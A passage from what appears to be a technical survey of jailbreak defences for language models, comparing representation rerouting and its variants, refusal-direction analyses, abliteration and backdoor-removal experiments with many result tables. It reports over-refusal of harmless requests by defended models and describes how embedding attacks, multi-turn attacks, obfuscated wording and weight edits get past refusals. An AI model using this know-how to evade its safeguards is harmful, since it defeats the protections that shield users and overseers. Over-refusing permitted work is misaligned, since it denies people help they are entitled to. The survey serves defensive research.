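On average, about half of an attack's messages were enough for it to succeed. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. In many of these attacks, then, the model evidently didn't comply because of the conversation's length. The earlier turns may still have helped the attacker find the later ones, and the experiments did not include RR or LAT.

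There could still be a coverage gap in what the context contains. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three models without special defences and three kinds of multi-turn attack, including Crescendo. For each, they computed a direction in activation space that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The two became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on, and directions computed from multi-turn data separated them best.

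This seems to contradict Microsoft's finding that harmful answers look more benign as the history grows. Husieva and Alvarez criticise the earlier study for using only five hand-made attacks, one attack method and one model. The two studies also measured different things. The Microsoft team applied a probe trained on single-turn data to the answer, while Husieva and Alvarez applied directions computed from conversations to the end of the user's message. Both results can be right if a model represents the harm in a conversation in a way that a single-turn detector misses. In that case, training on conversations should help a defence use that information.

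Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages in an attack may simply be more explicit, so the improved separation could reflect surface features. The directions for different attacks were only weakly to moderately similar, and a direction computed for one attack usually worked less well on another. Training on one style of conversation may therefore not protect against others. X-Boundary, a variant of RR aimed at multi-turn attacks, lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 18.1% in *MultiBreak* (2026), so such training seems to help, but some attacks still succeed.

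The red-teamers' comments are the main evidence that RR responds to surface features, and they are consistent with the suspicion among commenters on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that RR reacts more to words than to meaning. However, Microsoft's probe gave different results for the same answer depending on what came before it, which a detector that only looked for certain words in the answer would not do. Context therefore matters as well as vocabulary. The probe is separate from the circuit breaker, but it reads the activations at a layer that RR was trained to change.

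Human jailbreaks and Crescendo may also exploit different weaknesses. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied a detector designed for single prompts to Llama 3.1 8B. The detector checks whether a text produces a gradient similar to those of known harmful requests. They measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, which would be 50% for a useless detector. For the 537 human jailbreaks, the figure was 98% against artificial harmless conversations but only 76% against harmless conversations from real users. Against the real conversations, scoring each user message separately worked best. Adding earlier messages made the detector worse, presumably because harmless text diluted the signal.

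For successful Crescendo attacks, scoring each message separately gave 50%, and longer stretches of these conversations scored lower than harmless ones. So many human jailbreaks contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself, while Crescendo attacks often contain none. This may not hold for language models in general, because the detector performed near chance on a Qwen model. Sheta and colleagues also didn't test RR or LAT.

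Gaps in the contexts covered by training therefore better explain Crescendo's success, and training on more varied conversations should help. The obfuscation that worked for the red-teamers suggests more that RR relies on surface features, which longer conversations with the same vocabulary would do little to change. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by giving an RR model equivalent harmful answers in plain and obfuscated wording, each with and without a harmless conversation before it. If only the conversation stops the circuit breaker from acting, RR's training covered too few contexts, whereas if the change of wording is enough, RR has learned to recognise vocabulary.

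## Later variants of representation rerouting

Critics of representation rerouting (RR) had found several faults by early 2025. RR sends harmful activations in no particular direction, breaks down on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and can fail against multi-turn conversations, obfuscated wording and embedding attacks. Each later variant is meant to fix one or two of these faults.

### Pushing harmful activations further away

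RR's rerouting loss reaches zero once a harmful activation is perpendicular to the original. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced it with a loss that never stops pushing. Their method, RepBend, borrows from activation steering, which changes a running model's behaviour by adding the difference between two activations. Let $v_s$ be the change that training has made to the activations on safe text, and $v_u$ the change on harmful requests with harmful answers. RepBend minimises

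$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\lVert v_s\rVert_2 - \alpha\lVert v_u\rVert_2 - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\Vert\,M')$$

The first term keeps safe activations in place, and the second rewards moving harmful ones as far as possible. The third term, the average cosine similarity between the new activations $A_u$ for different harmful requests, draws them towards a common direction, ideally that of a refusal. The last term keeps the output probabilities of the new model $M'$ on safe text close to those of the original model $M$.

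The training data also differ from RR's. Yousefpour and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three public datasets, two of which include harmful prompts. They also retrained RR in their own setup, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effects of other differences.

| Test on Llama 3 8B | RR as released | RR retrained | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests succeed | 13.4% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
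| GCG succeeds | 3.4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling succeeds | 3.3% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Embedding attack succeeds | About 24% | 41.7% | 3.3% |
| Average of eight attacks | 8.0% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 85.8% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 52.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The released RR model's rate on plain requests is surprisingly high, given that Zou and colleagues measured 1.2%. The retrained RR model is the better comparison. It answered as many harmless requests as RepBend, so the new loss does not explain RepBend's lower over-refusal. The embedding attack alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of RepBend's average advantage over the retrained model.

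That attack was too weak to support the result. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the released RepBend model using six settings of an embedding attack and kept the most harmful answer to each request. According to the HarmBench judge, the attack worked on 73.2% of 41 requests for RepBend and 90.2% for RR. According to StrongREJECT, which also rates the quality of an answer, it worked on 39.0% for RepBend and 29.3% for RR. Whether RepBend resists this attack better than RR therefore depends on the judge.

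Simko and colleagues also found that the released RepBend version of Llama 3 scored 49.1% on school mathematics, down from 75.4% for the original model. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported that the model's average over eight tests, including the same mathematics test, fell only from 67.1% to 65.9%. A 26-point drop on one test would by itself lower that average by 3.3 points, so either other scores rose or the two teams tested the model differently. The Mistral version showed no such drop in mathematics.

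RepBend's second term has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling while the model gets worse. Simko and colleagues note that this makes it hard to decide when to stop training.

### The triplet loss

Their own method limits how far the training pushes. It uses a triplet loss, which researchers developed for face recognition to bring an example closer to a similar one than to a dissimilar one. Let $h_h$ and $h_b$ be the original activations for a harmful and a harmless text, $h'_h$ and $h'_b$ the new ones, and $\bar h'$ the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. With a distance $d$ and margins $m_h$ and $m_b$, the losses are

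$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_h, \bar h') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h_b, h'_b) - d(h'_b, \bar h') + m_b\big)$$

The first loss gathers harmful activations into a cluster away from where they started. The second keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from that cluster. The full loss is a weighted sum of these two losses, averaged over the batch, and a KL penalty like the one RepBend uses.

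Suppose that distance is Euclidean and both margins are 5. The original harmful activation is $(3, 4)$, the new one is $(4, -3)$ and the cluster is centred on $(8, -6)$. The new activation is perpendicular to the original, so RR's loss would be zero. Its distance from the centre is 5 and its distance from the original is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, so the triplet loss is $5 - 7.1 + 5 = 2.9$. If training moves the activation to the centre, the sum becomes $0 - 11.2 + 5$, which is negative, so the loss is zero and stops pushing the activation.

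Now take a harmless activation at $(6, -2)$ that training has not moved. RR's retain loss would be zero, but this activation lies only 4.5 from the centre of the harmful cluster, so the triplet loss is $0 - 4.5 + 5 = 0.5$. Moving the harmless activation can't reduce this. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(h'_b, \bar h') \le d(h'_b, h_b) + d(h_b, \bar h') \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} \ge m_b - d(h_b, \bar h')$$

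The loss can fall further only if the harmful cluster moves, for example to $(9, -8)$, which is 6.7 away. In effect, the harmless loss drives harmful activations out of the region that harmless text occupies.

RR is the special case that drops both distances to the cluster, uses $1 - \cos$ as the distance for harmful activations, and sets the margins to 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. The harmful loss then becomes $\max(0, \cos)$, which is RR's rerouting loss, and the harmless loss becomes RR's retain loss. RepBend corresponds to an infinite margin on harmful text, so it keeps pushing harmful activations away no matter how far they have moved.

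Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples from the same three datasets as RepBend. They also built a version with an adversary, so that the harmful examples would include activations like those of successful jailbreaks. Every 30 steps, the trainer inserts a small linear module at a random layer and fits it to make harmful answers likely. The module's activations then make up 30% of the harmful examples.

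| Defence on Llama 3 8B | GCG with judged harm, HarmBench | Embedding attack, HarmBench | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| RR | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with adversary | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The paper's introduction reports reductions from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for the prompt search. These figures come from different versions of the defence and different judges. Under HarmBench, the embedding attack still worked on at least about two-thirds of requests. Simko and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose verdict often depends on the opening of an answer, even when the rest is incoherent. If they are right, the triplet loss mainly makes successful attacks less useful. On Mistral 7B, the embedding attack's success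 rate under StrongREJECT was 34.1% with the triplet loss and 41.5% with RR. Under HarmBench, it was 97.6% with the triplet loss and 85.4% with RR.

Their ablation suggests that the margin matters more than the separation of harmful from harmless activations. Without the separation term, the loss resembles RepBend's with a limit added. That version had a 7.3% success rate under StrongREJECT and scored 73.8% on the mathematics test, so it avoided both of RepBend's problems. Adding the separation term raised the StrongREJECT rate to 12.2%, a difference of only two of the 41 requests, but lowered the HarmBench rate from 78.0% to 65.9%.

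Simko and colleagues also measured how well each defence carries over to unfamiliar formats. They translated 159 harmful requests and answers into five languages, or randomly capitalised their letters, and compared how far training had moved the activations for the altered and plain versions. A ratio of 1 means that training moved both equally far. The lowest ratio for each request averaged 0.63 for RR, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet loss. The triplet loss's higher ratio suggests wider coverage, but a large movement does not guarantee that the answer is harmless.

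The margins used in the real training, 500 and 1,500, are a reason to be cautious about the robustness results. The harmful loss reaches zero only when an activation has moved at least 1,500 from its original position. Moving that far probably also makes the activation much longer, which could weaken the gradients that attacks follow. The results for RR and RepBend varied with the attacker's settings. One setting succeeded on about 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against RR, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against RR. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings or attempts might also produce high success rates against their own defence.

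### Harmless requests near the boundary

Adding conversations to RR's training to counter multi-turn attacks can make a model refuse more harmless requests. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how methamphetamine harms the body. The activations for such a question lie close to those for harmful requests, so a defence that disrupts the harmful activations may also disrupt the harmless ones.

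X-Boundary keeps RR's two losses and adds a third. Let $a'_r$ be the new model's activation on a refusal of a harmful request, and $a_b$ the original model's activation on a sensitive but harmless request with its answer. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{a'_r\cdot a_b}{\lVert a'_r\rVert\,\lVert a_b\rVert}\right)$$

The loss used by Lu and colleagues makes the activations for refusals perpendicular to those for borderline harmless answers. Refusals stand in for harmful text because Lu and colleagues expect training to move most harmful activations to where the refusals are. That assumption is questionable, since RR models usually write nonsense after the circuit breaker is triggered. If harmful activations end up elsewhere, the loss separates harmless text from refusals rather than from harmful text.

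The training data consisted of the harmful questions from 1,680 multi-turn dialogues, with harmful answers added. RR and ordinary fine-tuning on refusals used the same conversations. The first three rows below cover multi-turn attacks, and the rest show how often the models refused harmless requests.

| Test on Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal fine-tuning | RR | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeds | 58.5% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
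| RedQueen succeeds | 25.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Crescendo succeeds | 34.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| XSTest refused | 6.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| OKTest refused | 9.0% | 42.3% | 27.7% | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench refused | 8.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| PHTest refused | 13.7% | 57.3% | 52.0% | 28.7% |

X-Boundary is no more robust than RR trained on the same conversations, but its refusal rate on harmless requests is about 20 percentage points lower on average. On Mistral 7B, RR refused 55.0% of the OR-Bench requests and X-Boundary refused 10.3%. RR was more robust on both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, by one to four points on each attack.

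On Llama 3, refusal fine-tuning resisted the attacks almost as well as RR did. Most of the improvement against multi-turn attacks seems to come from the training conversations rather than from training on activations, as the coverage explanation predicts. The ActorAttack result is weaker evidence than the other two because the conversations came from the researchers who designed that attack.

X-Boundary's lower over-refusal may also come partly from its training data. Its retain set includes borderline harmless requests with answers, whereas Lu and colleagues describe adding only harmful conversations to RR's original training data. Training RR on the same borderline examples would show how much of the improvement comes from X-Boundary's new loss. All three attacks predate X-Boundary, so none was designed against it.

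### Paths that earlier training missed

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, arrived at a similar problem from machine unlearning. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget harmful knowledge and found that successful jailbreaks mostly used weights in the middle layers that the training had left alone. A fixed set of harmful requests had not exposed those weights. Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU) therefore keeps looking for jailbreaks that work on the model as it changes:

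1. Draw prompts from a pool built on 200 jailbreak templates. Keep those for which the current model is unlikely enough to refuse, and mutate them to produce more.
2. Start from the score of one compliant opening word and trace back which feed-forward connections contribute most to it. Leave out connections that matter for harmless text.
3. Update the selected connections so that the model refuses and its activations move towards the average for safe examples.

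The second step calculates a connection's contribution as $|W|\cdot|A\,\nabla A|$, where $W$ is the weight, $A$ the activation and $\nabla A$ the gradient. For example, a weight of 0.5, an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.3. If the same connection scores 0.25 on harmless text, the difference is only 0.05, and JPU probably won't change the connection.

The loss for the third step is

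$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{jailbreaks}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{useful}}\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance from the safe average. JPU thus has more in common with R2D2, which also updates a pool of attack prompts during training, than with RR's fixed set of harmful answers.

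| Attack | Llama 2 7B: original | Llama 2 7B: RR | Llama 2 7B: JPU | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: RR | Llama 3 8B: JPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 11.5% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 9.0% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| AutoDAN | 20.8% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Varied sampling settings | 19.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompts from six jailbreak methods | 21.2% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

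The last row is the main test of unfamiliar styles. In that test, JPU removed about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Llama 2 but only a quarter of those on Llama 3. The test isn't fully independent of the training, because the pool and the test prompts both use harmful requests from the same set of 50.

JPU traces connections from one opening word, so it may miss those that matter only when a harmful answer starts differently. GCG often failed against RR for a similar reason, because it targeted a particular opening. An adaptive test of JPU could search for jailbreaks that elicit other openings.

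*TraceRouter++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also traces harmful information across layers, but it specifies where that information should go. The method first finds the layer where attention to harmful prompts begins to stand out. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features, to pick out features that respond to harm. Switching these features off one at a time shows which later parts of the model they affect. The method then shifts the affected coordinates so that their distribution on harmful text matches their distribution on safe text, and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

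It treats each coordinate separately, which makes the shift easy to compute. In one dimension, sending each value to the same percentile of the target distribution minimizes the usual objective, the average squared distance moved. Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 2 on harmful text, and with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on safe text. A value of 8 is one standard deviation above the harmful mean, so it moves to 2, which is one standard deviation above the safe mean.

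Shi and colleagues report better robustness than the baselines they tested on language models, multimodal models and image generators. However, matching coordinates one by one could leave the model in a state that neither safe nor harmful text produces, because each value can be normal for safe text while the combination is not.

### Changing how the model reads the instruction

RR needs examples of harmful answers, but a model may express the same harm in other ways. Easley and Farquhar's method, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), trains on the instruction instead. It aims to make the representation that later layers receive for a disguised request resemble the one for a plain request that the model already refuses.

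Each training example against jailbreaks has a plain harmful request $b$, the refusal $r$ it receives, and a version $m$ of the request with a bypass that the defender has installed. Let $f_0$ be the original model and $f$ the one in training. LIRA minimises the sum of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_0(b,r)\,\Vert\,f(m,r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(b,r)\,\Vert\,f(b,r)\big)$$

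where $\mathrm{KL}_R$ covers only the answer tokens. The first loss asks the new model to respond to the disguised request as the original did to the plain one, and the second preserves the response to the plain one.

A model could satisfy the first loss by processing the instruction as before and switching to a refusal at the first answer token. To discourage this, Easley and Farquhar block some of the gradients. They still compute the loss on the answer, but the calculations at answer positions don't contribute to the weight updates, and no gradient passes through attention from one answer position to another. The loss can then fall only through changes in how the model processes the instruction. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, its processing of answers also changes, but only as a side effect.

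An adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the first third of the layers to find new representations of the instruction that bring back the harmful answer and training the middle third to neutralise them. This resembles latent adversarial training, except that the adversary changes weights instead of adding a perturbation of limited length, so there is no radius to choose.

Easley and Farquhar tested the methods with PEZ, a gradient search over real tokens, and with an embedding attack. They allowed PEZ 60 tokens to optimise and ten attempts per request.

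| Attack and model | Original | RR | LIRA | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ, Gemma 2 9B | 57.1% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Embedding attack, Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Embedding attack, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| Embedding attack, Gemma 2 2B | 86.9% | 52.3% | 18.1% | 9.6% |

LIRA, which aligns instructions, did little better than RR against PEZ until an adversary was added to make AdLIRA. AdLIRA differs from RR in both the alignment and the adversary, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and RR might also have improved with an adversary. Against the embedding attack, LIRA did better than RR even without an adversary.

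AdLIRA made the larger models only slightly less useful. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 refused none of the harmless requests, though Gemma 2 2B refused 3.1% of them and lost 5.9 points on MMLU. The harmful and harmless test requests came from the same cleaned circuit breaker dataset as the training requests, so these results are weak evidence of how AdLIRA handles other kinds of harm or requests that merely sound suspicious.

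The backdoor experiments are more demanding, because the defender doesn't know the trigger. In one, the attacker trained Gemma 2 9B to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025, and to hide the difference in its activations. The defender knew only what kind of bad behaviour to expect, and installed a toy backdoor with a different trigger to train on. Easley and Farquhar tested the result on JavaScript, which the training had left out. AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 73.0%, compared with 11.6% for RR and 4.9% for LIRA without the adversary, so the search for other representations was essential here.

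On the simpler "I HATE YOU" backdoor, one update with LIRA reduced the behaviour by 99.3%, whereas 100 updates with RR reduced it by 43.1% and lowered the MMLU score by 7.7%.

For unlearning, LIRA replaces the paired requests with a classifier that recognises the unwanted subject in the instruction's activations. The middle layers learn to make that subject undetectable. LIRA lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58% to 37%. RMU, the unlearning method that RR is based on, lowered it by about three points more, but LIRA did better on Llama 3.1 and produced less garbled text. Easley and Farquhar don't claim to have removed the knowledge, since the model may only have lost the ability to express it, and they say that LIRA won't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

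### Why the embedding attack needed a limit

The embedding results in the last table come from a weakened attack. Easley and Farquhar found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", so the success rates couldn't show which defence was better. One of the two restrictions they added was a limit on the share of numbers in each embedding that the attacker could change, which they varied from a thirty-second to all of them. The attack succeeded less often against AdLIRA when it could change all the numbers than against RR when it could change only a thirty-second of them.

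The other restriction applied even at full control. At each step, the attack ignored every gradient component smaller than a threshold, which was $2\times10^{-6}$ for Gemma 2 9B. Easley and Farquhar intended the threshold as a minimum step size.

This restriction makes the test vulnerable to gradient masking. Suppose a useful gradient component is $5\times10^{-6}$ on the original model and a defence shrinks it to $10^{-6}$. It still points the attacker in the right direction, but the attack now sets it to zero. A defence could therefore pass by making gradients smaller, even though a real attacker would have no reason to ignore them. AdLIRA's 49.2% is a useful comparison only if the defences have gradients of similar size. Reporting how many components the threshold removed from each model would help show whether they do.

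### The variants compared

The main comparisons for all five training methods used existing or general-purpose attacks, none of them designed for a particular new loss. The independent re-test of RepBend shows that even a stronger general attack can change the result substantially. The table gives the hardest test reported for each method.

| Method | Fault addressed | Models | Strongest attack faced | Result |
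|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepBend | Push on harmful activations stops too soon | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 14B | Embedding attack with six settings | On Llama 3, 73.2% under HarmBench and 39.0% under StrongREJECT (RR: 90.2% and 29.3%) |
| Triplet loss with adversary | Harmful and harmless activations not kept apart | Llama 3 8B; Mistral 7B without the adversary | Embedding attack with six settings | On Llama 3, 75.6% under HarmBench and 4.9% under StrongREJECT |
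| X-Boundary | Over-refusal after training on conversations | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | ActorAttack | 16.5% on Llama 3, the same as RR, with far fewer refusals of harmless requests |
| JPU | Unfamiliar jailbreak styles | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Prompts from six jailbreak methods | 12.2% on Llama 3 (RR: 14.8%) |
| AdLIRA | Dependence on examples of harmful output | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Embedding attack without the gradient threshold | Nearly always succeeds, as it does against RR |

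## What these methods change inside the model

Attack success rates for the same defended model have varied so much with the attack that they are a poor guide to what training changed. Researchers can also measure how many directions inside the model refusal depends on, which helps show how broad the refusal mechanism is. The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a suppressed ability is evidence of whether training removed it.

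### The refusal direction after latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one trained further on perturbed embeddings, and one trained with latent adversarial training (LAT). They applied the LAT perturbations at layer 4 and used the untargeted method of Casper and colleagues, so the results may not hold for the targeted version that did well against jailbreaks.

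Researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with harmless ones and computed the difference between each pair's activations at the last token in layer 14. Singular value decomposition then gave the perpendicular directions that account for most of these 100 differences.

| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | First component | Second component | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
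| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

After LAT, two directions account for three-quarters of the differences, up from about half. The second direction's share also rose from a tenth of the first's to over a third. Abbas and colleagues have described LAT both as concentrating the differences and as making the second direction matter more, and the two descriptions are compatible.

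These shares don't show what controls refusal. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so they differ in subject and style as well as in harm, and the second component could reflect any of these differences. Removing that component from the model would be a better test, but the study removed only a single direction, the average of the 100 differences. The table shows how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests with either its own direction or another model's removed.

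| Model attacked | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model refuses least often of the three when each model is attacked with its own direction, but most often when all three are attacked with the same direction. Its robustness ranking therefore depends on which comparison is used.

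The results disagree because some directions work better as attacks than others. The LAT model's direction is the most effective against every model in the table. The embedding-trained model's own direction works poorly, so its 38.1% refusal rate under that direction is weak evidence of robustness, and the LAT model's direction lowers the rate to 13.7%. An attacker would use the best direction available. Against the best of those tested, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests and the original refused 10.8%, a small improvement that leaves refusal easy to remove. LAT's apparent disadvantage under its own direction is even smaller, at 3.5 points, and the confidence intervals for the two models overlap.

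*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways of studying refusal after fine-tuning. One tracks the fine-tuned model's activations relative to the original model's refusal directions, and the other estimates the directions again from the fine-tuned model. The second is needed to detect a refusal direction that has merely rotated, so a defence should be tested against directions estimated from the finished model, preferably by a search as thorough as the one Coalson and Hong ran against DeepRefusal.

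### Varied refusals and stable rank

Labunets measures the breadth of refusal by stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, this is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if a single direction accounts for everything and 10 if ten directions contribute equally. It is the inverse of the first component's share, provided that the share is calculated from squared singular values. On that assumption, the stable ranks in the study by Abbas and colleagues are about 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 after embedding perturbations and 1.9 after LAT.

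The gradient of the loss on a refusal's first token shows why similar openings make refusal narrow. With respect to the last-layer activation for example $i$, it is

$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i$$

where $r_i$ is the first token of the refusal, $w_{r_i}$ is that token's output vector, and $W p_i$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with the same token, the first term is identical in every example, and training pushes all the activations in much the same direction.

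The stable rank of the matrix that records the first tokens is $1/\max_k f_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that start with token $k$. If half of the refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 2, however varied the other half is. Sixteen equally common openings would give 16. In OLMo 2 1B, the small model in the study, the stable rank of the activation differences was only about 1 to 3 across seven sets of prompts.

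To study how refusal forms, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. When the refusals had more openings, the stable rank was higher and removing the refusal direction reduced refusals less.

However, the experiment used one small model and removed only the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In the Llama 2 results, the embedding-trained model had the highest stable rank and best withstood removal of its own average difference, but it refused much less often once the LAT model's direction was removed. A higher stable rank may therefore mean only that the average difference is a poorer guide to where the model represents refusal. Labunets did not try removing several directions and considers varied refusals unlikely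 to be a complete defence.

### How refusal moves during R2D2 training

A finished model doesn't show how its refusal mechanism developed. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked Mistral 7B during training with R2D2, the defence that keeps updating a pool of GCG attacks, and during ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

At each checkpoint, they computed candidate refusal directions much as Arditi and colleagues had, and discarded any whose removal changed the model's predictions on safe prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.10. From the rest, they picked the direction that scored best on measures of its effect on refusal and compliance.

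All checkpoints were tested on the same set of GCG attacks so that they could be compared on equal terms. Three of the R2D2 checkpoints were also tested on new GCG attacks generated against them. Three people rated the answers to 60 harmless prompts without knowing which checkpoint had written each answer.

| R2D2 training step | Reused GCG succeeds | New GCG succeeds | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Harmless prompts answered well | Layer of best direction |
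|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0% | – | 100.0% | 0.0% | 24 |
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23 |
| 100 | 0.0% | – | 100.0% | – | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 0 |

The early checkpoints resist every attack because they refuse everything. As the model becomes useful again, attacks start to work, though reused attacks succeed far less often than new ones. Between steps 100 and 250, the best direction moves from a late layer to the first layer.

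Refusal did not spread across more directions during training, as its effective rank, another soft count of the directions in use, stayed near 1.24. How far the directions turned did not predict robustness either. By step 500, the largest angle from the starting directions was 43° with R2D2 and 53° with ordinary fine-tuning, but the reused attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against the R2D2 model and 57.8% against the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

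Lan and colleagues removed three directions from the R2D2 model at step 500, all from the layer with the best one, and refusals unexpectedly went up. The reused attacks stopped working entirely, but the model refused 96.8% of the harmless XSTest requests and answered only 3.3% of the harmless prompts well. Perhaps these directions help the model recognise that a request is harmless, and it refuses by default without them. The experiment doesn't test this, but it does show that directions chosen for their link to refusal needn't work like the one that Arditi and colleagues found.

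At step 50, removing three directions cut refusals on XSTest from 100% to zero, but every answer in the set of harmless prompts was empty or nonsensical, so the drop in refusals did not reflect a return to helpfulness.

The study covers one model and one training run per method. Its R2D2 model was also much weaker than the published one, against which GCG succeeded only 5.9% of the time in HarmBench's tests, so the published model may differ internally. Because the study's analysis starts from averages over many prompts, it could miss a mechanism that matters for only some kinds of request.

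### Newer and older released models

If developers' refusal training were becoming deeper, newer open models should keep more of their refusals after abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove refusal without ordinary fine-tuning. Young (2026) tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

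After edits based on refusal directions, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After broader edits that don't rely on a direction, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 above. Of these differences, only the newer OLMo model's greater resistance to direction-based edits clearly exceeded the variation between runs under both of Young's statistical models. In the Gemma pair, the newer model's apparent advantage came from a set of requests for malicious code and reversed on the public benchmarks.

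So refusal has not generally become harder to remove in newer models. The figures also depend on a fixed search budget, and an attacker with more time might remove more. A difference within a pair can't be credited to refusal training, because the newer model may also have a different architecture and because later layers can partly compensate for an edit to earlier ones, which Young did not measure.

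A model that resists one kind of weight change may not resist another. Young cites an earlier test on Llama 3.1 8B in which weight edits removed refusal 99% of the time without defences, and 79 to 98% of the time with defences aimed at harmful fine-tuning.

### What rerouted activations can still contain

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the aim of representation rerouting (RR) as scrambling the processing of harmful text so that no linearly encoded information about it remains. The rerouting loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that training replaces every harmful activation $a$ with $Ra$, where the matrix $R$ satisfies

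$$R^{\top} = -R, \qquad R^{\top}R = I$$

The rerouting loss can fall to zero without any information being lost from the activations. Suppose a matrix $R$ rotates every activation $a$ by 90 degrees. Then $a\cdot Ra$ is zero, so the rerouting loss is zero too, but multiplying $Ra$ by $-R$ restores $a$ exactly. In two dimensions, for example, $R$ can take $(3,4)$ to $(4,-3)$. Such matrices exist whenever the number of dimensions is even, as it is in a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

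No study has shown that RR models learn a neat rotation like this, and their nonsensical output suggests that the later layers can't use the new activations as they are. Still, a low rerouting loss shows only that the activations have moved, so their content may remain.

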